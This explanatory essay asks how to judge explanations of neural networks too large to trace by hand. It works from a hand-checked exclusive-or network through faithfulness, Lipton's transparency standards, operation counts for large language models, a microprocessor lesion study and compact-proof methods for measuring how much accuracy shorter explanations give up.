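# Judging explanations of neural networks too large to trace step by step

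## What is a step-by-step explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Such programs recognise faces, translate text and run chatbots. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are good enough. The people who ran the training usually can't tell how the finished network does its job, but anyone with a copy of it can list every addition and multiplication that leads from a given input to its output.

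That list is a literal step-by-step explanation, and it is completely accurate. For a tiny network, it is also easy to read. For a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the list contains billions of operations, so people need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Units, layers and the forward pass

The building block of a network is the unit. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, a unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A very common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

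activation = relu(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and after that they stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

A network's units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it, up to the output. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An arithmetic operation here means one addition or multiplication of two numbers, which engineers call a "floating-point operation", or FLOP. Subtraction counts as adding a negative number. The trace of a forward pass is the complete list of its operations and intermediate values.

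### A network small enough to trace

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the simple kind then in use can compute it, which made it the standard textbook case for why networks need hidden layers. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution that goes back to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and an output y:

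h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Take the input (1, 1). The sum is 2, so h1 is 2. Subtracting 1 leaves 1, so h2 is 1. Doubling h2 gives 2, and 2 − 2 is 0, which is the right answer. Here are all four cases:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h2 | 2·h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
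| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each row takes five operations if the network adds the inputs separately for each hidden unit, so the whole table takes twenty. Counting every multiplication by 1 and every addition of 0 as well gives twelve per row. Every value in the table is exact, and the table includes every possible input, because two numbers that can each be 0 or 1 allow only four combinations. A patient twelve-year-old could check it in a couple of minutes.

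Every network has a trace like this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the "straightforward explanation". They point out that it amounts to a formal proof, since the trace of a network f on an input x proves that f(x) = y. They also think it is typically a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

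A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with one forward pass for each. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits a complete language model, including its training, into 200 lines of plain Python. Karpathy says of the much larger programs that companies use, "Everything else is just efficiency." The program operates only on single numbers, mostly by adding and multiplying, with a few other functions such as the exponential. According to *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a university exercise that uses the program, the model has 4,192 parameters and learned from 32,033 first names to make up new ones. Its layers are more elaborate than those of the exclusive-or network, which has nine parameters, but its trace is the same sort of object, only much longer.

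### The short explanation

There is another way to explain the exclusive-or network: it counts the ones, and cancels the count when there are two.

On this account, h1 is the count. The second unit, h2, is zero unless both inputs are 1, and its weight in the last step is −2 because it has to cancel a count of 2. None of this explanation is in the table. The table has a column with the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, but the reader has to notice that the column is a count.

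The counting account is more useful than the table for answering questions about a slightly different network. Suppose the −2 becomes −1. A reader with only the table has to redo the arithmetic, but a reader with the counting account can see immediately that a count of two now drops to one instead of zero. The output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the network computes "or". The account also makes it obvious that (0, 1) and (1, 0) get the same treatment because both contain a single one. Jurafsky and Martin observe geometrically that the hidden layer merges these two inputs into one point, h = (1, 0), and that this merger lets the output unit solve the problem.

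The short account, "count the ones", applies to fewer inputs than the arithmetic. For the input (0.5, 0), the arithmetic gives 0.5, but "count the ones" doesn't help predict that output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr that helps distinguish these descriptions. Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the implementation of that algorithm in some machinery. For this network, the task is exclusive-or, the algorithm is count-and-cancel, and the trace describes the implementation.

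### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a weak sense of faithfulness from a strong one. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model. An explanatorily faithful one also gets the intermediate steps right, meaning that at each layer it predicts activations close to the model's real ones over a stated range of inputs.

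A rival explanation of the exclusive-or network is that it compares the two inputs and outputs 1 if they differ. One can build a network that does this, with relu(x1 − x2) and relu(x2 − x1) as the hidden units and their sum as the output. It gets all four cases right, so the rival explanation is behaviourally faithful to the original network, but it is wrong about the internal computation. For the input (1, 1), the comparing network has hidden values 0 and 0, while the original has 2 and 1. The comparing network also has different hidden values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the original has the same values for both.

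A third account is harder to judge. In it, h1 detects whether at least one input is 1, h2 detects whether both are, and the output is 1 when only the first condition holds. For (1, 1), h1 has the value 2, but a yes-or-no detector would give 1, so on a strict reading the account doesn't match. If any value above zero counts as "yes", every step matches. So even with nine parameters and a full trace, whether an explanation is faithful can depend on how loosely one translates numbers into words.

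Even a small trained network can have many conflicting step-by-step explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then checked every possible sub-network. They found 85 that compute the function perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label the units in each one as logic gates ("and", "or" and so on) that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per sub-network, more than 45,000 in total. Most of these labellings contradict one another, although the trace for any given input is unique. Méloux and colleagues concede that toy networks are very different from language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks, which seems fair.

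An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers, whether or not it is faithful. The comparison story is plausible because "1 if the inputs differ" is practically the definition of exclusive-or, and many people would accept it as an account of the mechanism without questioning it.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it describes the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Explanations can also improve people's decisions without describing how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that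 highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights when the model was right, but the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. The exclusive-or network is an exception, since anyone can compare a proposed explanation with the table line by line. That check depends on the reader being able to get through the table. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a realistic model can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation, which by definition loses information. They would rather researchers measure degrees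 of faithfulness and say for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

All this assumes that someone can read the trace. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is the best-known attempt to spell out what that requires. Lipton complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without defining the word, and a March 2026 survey, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reports that it still has no formal definition. Lipton distinguished explanations that people produce after the fact from transparency, meaning some grasp of how the model itself works. He divided transparency further, according to whether it concerns the whole model, its parts or its training.

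The standard for the whole model is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. The exclusive-or network meets this standard easily. Lipton noted that the standard could apply to the size of the model or to the amount of work in a single run, and that one can be large while the other is small. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may contain thousands of questions but need only a dozen for any one case.

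Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he added that human cognition is limited enough to confine the ambiguity to perhaps several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). One reader may lose patience after fifty steps and another may work through fifty thousand, a gap of three orders of magnitude, but nobody works through fifty billion. A model can therefore be clearly past the limit even though the limit is imprecise.

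No type of model is transparent by nature. A linear model (a single weighted sum) with an enormous number of inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* notes that even when each rule is trivial, there can be too many for a person to work out the decision in their head.

A blog post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, argues that stepping through calculations is the wrong test. It proposes letting people study an algorithm for a few hours, then checking whether they can run it from memory with pen and paper. A person could pass by learning the rules of a game-playing search method, even if working through one game takes ages, but not by staring at a big table of weights. A commenter replied that the test really measures compressibility, or how few bits it takes to write the algorithm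 down. Others pointed out that a large decision tree would also fail. Someone could cheat by memorising all the parameters of a nine-parameter network, but to pass with a much larger one they would need something like the counting account.

Lipton's standard for a model's parts is decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. The exclusive-or network also meets this standard, once somebody notices that h1 is a count. Lipton warned against blindly trusting such explanations, even in linear models. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes data on old age or weak immune systems.

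Algorithmic transparency, finally, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. This doesn't apply to the exclusive-or example, because its weights came from a textbook, not training.

### What mechanistic interpretability aims at

Mechanistic interpretability research looks for explanations like "count the ones, and cancel when there are two" in networks that nobody designed. Its central question, in the words of *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is "what algorithm the model is implementing internally". Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as the number of ones. They also look for circuits, which are the parts of a network they think produce a particular behaviour.

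Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter definition. An explanation belongs to the field if it concerns the model itself rather than the software around it, refers to things that exist in the model, follows an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and could be refuted. A complete trace seems to meet all four conditions. But they also want explanations to be compact, useful and in terms of the features that the network learned, which counts against a complete trace.

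Whether such an explanation exists for a given network is an empirical question. Méloux and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the search for one: an algorithm simpler than the full network can account for its behaviour, and a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. Even if both hold, the algorithm might be too complicated for anyone to follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the limits of human comprehension among the field's open problems.

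## Why does an exact trace stop explaining as operations multiply?

A person can check the exclusive-or table in a couple of minutes. Checking a language model's operations the same way takes longer, and anyone who knows the model's size can estimate how much longer.

### Counting the operations

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that combines ordinary layers with "attention" steps, which bring in information from earlier tokens. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in the calculation for every token. The standard rule, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses, is that each parameter costs about two operations per token: one multiplication and one addition. The rule even works for the exclusive-or network, which has six weights and needs twelve operations per row on the full count. (The additions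 for the biases are part of the twelve.)

A model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a good laptop can run it. By the rule, it needs about 14 billion operations for one token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 444 years to work through them. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* gives an average of 0.75 words per token, so a thousand-token answer is about 750 words long and would take about 444,000 years by hand.

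These figures are too low. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another in the attention steps, which grow with the square of the text's length. The model also has to process the question's tokens before it can answer. And one operation per second is optimistic, because most of the numbers are decimals with several digits.

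By the same rule, Karpathy's *microgpt*, with 4,192 parameters, needs about 8,400 operations per token, which would take a person about two hours and twenty minutes. So a language model can be small enough to meet Lipton's standard of simulatability, at least if a few hours per token counts as a reasonable time.

Current models are far larger, though companies often keep their parameter counts secret. Epoch AI could only estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had between 100 and 400 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only about 104 billion are active at once, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many blocks of parameters ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds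 on, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Since only the active parameters are used in the arithmetic, K3.1 Pro performs about 208 billion operations per token. At one operation per second, working through a single token would take about 6,600 years.

Storing the trace is also a problem. If each result is stored in two bytes, as is common, the 7-billion-parameter model produces 28 gigabytes of results for one token and 28 terabytes for a thousand. Also recording the two numbers that went into each operation would triple this. The model's parameters take up only 14 gigabytes in the same format, so the trace for a single token is at least twice as big as the model. The trace also contains nothing new, since anyone with the model and the input can reproduce it.

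### Lee's argument from bounded rationality

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that length alone can ruin an explanation. In his lecture slides *Limits of Machines, Limits of Humans* (2022), he defines an explanation, in the classical sense, as a series of deductions that starts with data, follows the rules of logic, and ends with a conclusion. His definition of an algorithm is nearly the same, except that theSteps are not necessarily deductions and can follow any well-defined rules. Lee distinguishes the two by saying that an explanation is a short algorithm whose rules people have agreed on.

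How short an explanation must be depends on what people can manage. Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people can't make decisions by calculating which option is best, because the calculation is usually far too big. In chess, for example, nothing is hidden from the players, but they are still unsure what to do because they can't work out all the consequences. Simon called this limit "bounded rationality". Lee gives rough numbers for it, saying that people struggle with a few dozen steps while computers have no difficulty with billions.

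Lee doesn't cite an experiment for "a few dozen", and people can clearly do more with pen and paper. But the argument holds even if the figure is much too low. Fourteen billion steps is about 280 million times as many as fifty, so if Lee has underestimated people by a factor of a thousand, the trace is still about 280,000 times too long.

A better objection is that people do follow very long arguments. A mathematician reading a 200-page proof gets through thousands of small inferences by grouping them into lemmas (intermediate results), checking each lemma, and then using it without thinking about what went into it. That leaves only a few pieces to keep track of at any one time. I think Lee's claim still holds, but only if we change it slightly to say that each level of the argument has to be short. A trace has just one level, with nothing to mark where one lemma ends and the next begins.

 

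In his talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, Lee adds an analogy he credits to the philosopher John Searle. If everything follows from the laws of physics, then in principle the interactions of protons and electrons could explain the outbreak of the war in Ukraine. Nobody would find that explanation useful, and Lee thinks the same is largely true of explaining a network's decision by its arithmetic.

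By Lee's definition, the only thing wrong with a trace is its length, because everybody agrees on the rules of addition and multiplication. The analogy points to a second fault, because an account of the war in terms of particles would never mention a border, an army or a government. A reader who finished it would know where every electron went but would still have to work out which ones belonged to a tank.

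Lee also draws a much stronger conclusion, that explainable AI is "unachievable in any useful form", partly because neural networks may not fundamentally be algorithms. Engineers have replaced the middle layers of a network with a fixed physical object, such as a bucket of water or a bundle of carbon nanotubes, and trained only the last layer, with good results. Lee suggests that ordinary networks might likewise be simulations of something that isn't a computation. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out short explanations. We can't infer the length of the best description from the length of a trace, as "count the ones" shows on a tiny scale. Lee's talk also includes a more encouraging case. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have identified groups of them with specific functions, such as switching from one type of action to the next.

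### What a patient reader would still lack

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's complaint that a trace is neither concise nor illuminating contains several objections. The trace of a language model is too long to read, it covers only one input, and its terms mean nothing to the reader. An account can have any one of these faults without the others:

| Account | Short enough to read | Covers every input | Uses terms the reader knows |
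|---|---|---|---|
| Table for the exclusive-or network | Yes | Yes | No |
| One applicant's path through a bank's decision tree | Yes | No | Yes |
| A 5,000-page rulebook in plain English | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trace of a language model | No | No | No |

Patience can overcome only the length of an exact trace. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a reader who never got tired, never made a mistake and lived long enough could spend several centuries checking every operation. The reader could then confirm that the arithmetic leads to "Paris".

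Suppose somebody asks what the model would have written if the prompt had been about Italy. The trace of a dense model includes every weight, so the reader can use those weights to repeat the whole calculation with the new prompt. That takes several more centuries and produces a second trace. Neither trace contains a statement like "the model finds the capital of whichever country the prompt names", which, if true, would cover both prompts and many others. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the reader might not even be able to repeat the calculation, because the trace for one token involves less than 4% of the parameters and a different token may go to experts that are not in the trace.

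A reader with unlimited patience could eventually trace every possible prompt, because a model can only take in so much text and the number of prompts is therefore finite. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts that are exactly ten tokens long. But each trace would still be about one input, and the full set wouldn't show which inputs belonged together or why. The exclusive-or table has the same limitation, since it lists every case without mentioning counting.

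The trouble with the terms is easiest to see in a single line. A typical one might be:

0.0173 × −1.42 = −0.0246

The reader can confirm that this is correct to three figures but can't tell what 0.0173 measures, which might relate to countries, grammar, or both. Labelling the numbers one at a time won't always work either, because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several often unrelated concepts (*Unboxing the Black Box*).

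Knowing the program doesn't supply the missing terms. Lee's example is AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Its code describes how to build up a huge set of numbers by playing millions of games, and how to use them. According to Lee, the code contains no reasoning about Go itself. The same code with slightly different training would choose different moves, so Lee concludes that the explanation of a move must be somewhere in the numbers.

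The researcher Chris Olah, whom *Unboxing the Black Box* cites, compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Programmers use helpful names such as "total_price" in their code, but a compiler usually discards them when it turns the code into machine instructions. Someone could carry out those instructions by hand for years without realising that they were calculating a shopping bill. A neural network is harder to understand because nobody wrote such names for it to begin with.

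A reader who spent centuries on the trace might start to notice patterns, just as people notice that h1 is a count. But their understanding would then come from noticing the patterns rather than from following every step. They would have a new explanation, which they could write down without the trace.

### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment fairly close to this imaginary one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they took a computer chip that engineers understand completely and studied it as if it were a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed it under a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. The simulator gives the state of every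 transistor and the voltage on every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second, a level of detail neuroscientists don't have for any brain.

Jonas and Kording recorded the chip as it started up three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the recordings. They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and moves on to the next. The part that adds is built from one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

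Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked which of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest mattered for only some games, so a naive researcher might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which a game may happen to need at a given moment but which are not specific to it.

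Another method was to look for transistors whose activity follows something in the outside world, as neuroscientists do when they find a neuron that responds to a particular kind of image. A small number of transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel displayed on the screen. Jonas and Kording showed five of them, and knew from the chip's design that none has a direct role in setting the brightness.

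Other methods were partly successful. Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helps to predict later activity in another, a common way to look for causes in brain data. The test correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where results build up, but it missed the influence in the other direction. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six overall patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and a researcher new to the chip wouldn't have had that list.

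None of the methods uncovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, or the hierarchy from transistors up to adders. More data couldn't have helped, because there was no more data to collect about these runs.

Complete data is still useful. The wiring diagram made the simulator possible, and engineers do understand this chip. The study was also a hard test of the methods, because it covered only three games while they were starting up, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the recordings. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. They also describe their methods as "classic", and newer techniques were already available in 2017.

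The study matters for neural networks because researchers study them with similar methods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that leading researchers in mechanistic interpretability have called their field the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". Their standard tools include probes, which look for information in a network's activations, and patching, which swaps activations to see what changes. Both carry the risks that Jonas and Kording found. For example, if a model stops answering questions about France when a unit is removed, that doesn't show that the unit is specific to France.

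The comparison isn't perfect. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game's software, outside the chip, so no transistor could have been specific to the game in any deep sense. A language model's knowledge of France is in its weights, and some parts of the model may well be specialised. Researchers can also choose any input they like for a language model, while Jonas and Kording were limited to three games, which they couldn't play.

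### Letting a computer read the trace

A computer can check 14 billion operations in about a second, so people wouldn't need to read the trace themselves if its length were the only problem.

Mathematicians had a similar argument over the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a large number of cases and having a computer check them. There were too many cases to check by hand, and some mathematicians didn't accept the proof.

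In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be convincing, should be possible to write out in formal logic, and should be "surveyable", meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it. In his view, the Appel–Haken proof wasn't surveyable because a computer experiment filled a gap in the middle of it. He argued that accepting it as a proof would mean changing the meaning of "proof".

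The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students can't follow it, so it's not clear why we should reject one because professional mathematicians can't. Lipton similarly admits that "reasonable time" is subjective.

Better software has left very little doubt that the four-colour theorem is true. The computer scientist Georges Gonthier led a project to write out the whole proof in a language that a proof checker can read. A proof checker uses a small core program to test each logical step, so trusting an enormous proof only requires trusting that program, the axioms and the formal statement of the theorem. But the checker didn't make the proof any easier to survey, and a mathematician can't learn why four colours are enough from confirmation that every step is valid.

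A computer can verify a result by reading the trace, but verifying a result is different from understanding it. The same would be true if people did the checking. One early suggestion for unsurveyable proofs was to divide the work among many readers. The trace of a 7-billion-parameter model for one token has 14 billion lines, and there are about 8 billion people in the world. If everyone checked two lines, they could correctly check the whole trace in under a minute without anyone learning more about how the model works.

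We learn less from a trace than from the Appel–Haken proof, because the result a trace verifies isn't very interesting. Before 1976, nobody knew whether four colours were enough for every possible map, and the proof settled it. A trace proves only that one input leads to one output, which anyone can see by running the model.

The proof also has a part that people can understand. Appel and Haken listed map fragments and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that none of the fragments can appear in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and leave the checking of individual fragments to the computer. A trace contains only the computer's part, with no comparable reasoning for a person to follow.

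A more ambitious version of the reply is that the computer could do more than check the arithmetic. It could search the trace for patterns, run the model on millions of other inputs, or pass everything to a second AI model that writes a summary in plain English. All of this could be very useful, and much of interpretability research already works this way. But even if the computer did much of the shortening, people would still need a short explanation in familiar terms, and somebody would have to check whether it was faithful to the model.

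Computers are probably most useful for checking, as they were for Appel and Haken. A person or another program proposes a short account of what the network does, and a computer compares it with the actual values. For the exclusive-or network, this means checking four rows, one for each possible input. A language model has too many possible inputs to check, so the computer can only sample them. Even for a single input, a short account is unlikely to match all of the billions of values, so people have to decide how much mismatch to accept.

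## How much accuracy is lost when an explanation is made shorter?

For small networks, researchers can measure how far a short explanation departs from what the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this by turning explanations into mathematical proofs that a network answers at least a certain share of its inputs correctly. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a guarantee close to the network's real accuracy. If the explanation misses something important, the proof must be longer or the guarantee weaker.

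### Turning an explanation into a proof

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. This "brute-force" proof is exact and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes one full trace per input, which is infeasible for a language model. At the other extreme, proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no work, but researchers call this guarantee vacuous because it is true of every network.

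Gross and colleagues' method produces proofs between these two extremes. A researcher starts with an explanation, such as "the order of the inputs doesn't matter", and writes a program that reads the network's weights and uses the explanation to skip work, for example by checking one order instead of all of them. But the program can't rely on the explanation being exactly true. If the order has a slight effect somewhere inside the network, the program must count that effect as always pushing towards the wrong answer.

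Next, the researcher proves on paper that the program can never output a figure above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on the actual network then gives a lower bound, meaning a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is false, the bound is still valid but low.

The complete proof is the written argument plus the trace of the program's run. The trace is much longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound it proves by the true accuracy. As with the four-colour theorem, people can follow the general argument and leave the calculation to a computer.

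### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each trained from a different random starting point. Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The networks have one attention step and no ordinary layers, and their dimensions work out to 8,320 parameters, about twice as many as *microgpt*. On average, they get 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

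The attention step gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. Each number then adds to its own score as a possible answer, in proportion to its weight, and the network outputs the number with the highest score.

For the input (12, 49, 50, 3), this gives 50 about 77% of the weight and 49 nearly all the rest, so the answer is 50. For (50, 49, 49, 49), the single 50 gets about 53% and the three 49s share 47%, so a small disturbance could change the answer. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens for about 0.01% of inputs.

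Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof, using different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the overall pattern:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Time by hand, at one operation per second | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 4.5 million years | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate parts; order hardly matters | 2^25 (34 million) | About a year | 95.3% |
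| Sub-cubic | All of that, plus "larger numbers get more weight" | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 24 days | 70.2% |

The work in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64 here), while the number of inputs that brute force has to check grows with the fourth power. The cubic proof treats the network as a sum of three parts: one sets the attention weights, one does the copying, and one passes the last number straight through to the output. The program can calculate the tables for these parts once and reuse them. The proof also assumes the worst possible order for each set of numbers, which loses little accuracy because order hardly matters.

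The biggest saving comes from checking simpler inputs. The program replaces (12, 49, 50, 3) with inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and fill the other positions with copies of one other number, such as (12, 12, 50, 3) and (49, 49, 50, 3). Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type gets all the simpler versions right, it must also get the original right.

The sub-cubic proof relies on the attention mechanism. A number's weight depends almost entirely on its own size, so any number well below the largest gets very little weight. The program therefore groups these small numbers instead of checking each one, and assumes that the input contains whichever one would do the most damage when copied. It does something similar for the part that passes the last number through.

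The accuracy a proof can guarantee depends heavily on how the program combines worst cases. If it adds the worst cases of two quantities that both depend on the same number, the first may be at its worst when that number is 10 and the second when it is 40, which can't both happen at once. When the explanation shows that the second quantity depends mostly on the shared number, the program can move the part that depends on it into the first quantity before looking for worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy, for roughly the same number of operations.

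The first shortening makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy anyone can prove from the explanation by less than 5 percentage points. The second makes it only sixteen times shorter and lowers provable accuracy by another 25 points. The networks themselves are still right 99.92% of the time.

A weak bound could result from a poor explanation or just a clumsy proof, but there is some evidence that the explanation matters. Several of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern, based on the size of the number. In the 151 networks, this pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varies. The same kind of proof tended to give a tighter bound for networks with a higher ratio. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, though, the ratio accounted for only about 41% of the variation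 in tightness.

An explanation that is short to read can still need a long proof. "Give the larger numbers more weight and copy them" is one sentence, but the sub-cubic proof needs two million operations to guarantee 70% accuracy. The operation count measures how much checking remains after someone accepts the explanation's way of dividing up the problem.

### Two explanations of the same networks

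Compact proofs can also help when researchers disagree about how a network works. One such dispute involves networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 of these rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group. The network takes two rearrangements and outputs the combined one, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

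In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it works with cosets, which are sets such as "every rearrangement that moves object 2 to place 4". On their account, a hidden unit gets an input close to zero when the correct answer belongs to a particular set. Otherwise, the unit raises the scores of answers outside that set.

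Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by interfering with parts of the network to see whether its behaviour changed as they expected. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same tests on a network where they knew that account couldn't hold. The effects were in the same direction, so passing these tests was weak evidence for the coset account.

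Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of points. For five objects, a typical set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and rearranging the objects rearranges the points in the same way. Each earlier team had noticed a real property of the individual units, and Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from such a set. The two accounts were partial descriptions of one mechanism, and neither properly explained how the units work together.

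To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. The idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so one forward pass is enough to find how far the right answer's score leads the others. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is bigger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

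Wu and colleagues measured how much accuracy different explanations could guarantee for 100 networks. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average of 50.4%. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. They couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either, because it doesn't explain how the network's ReLU units carry out the multiplication.

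The 50.4% average is misleading, because the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of points. Among the 55% of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams described, so checking for them wouldn't have revealed the departures.

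The 0% bound for cosets is only weak evidence against that explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that translating an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, and that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. A vacuous bound therefore doesn't refute an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one.

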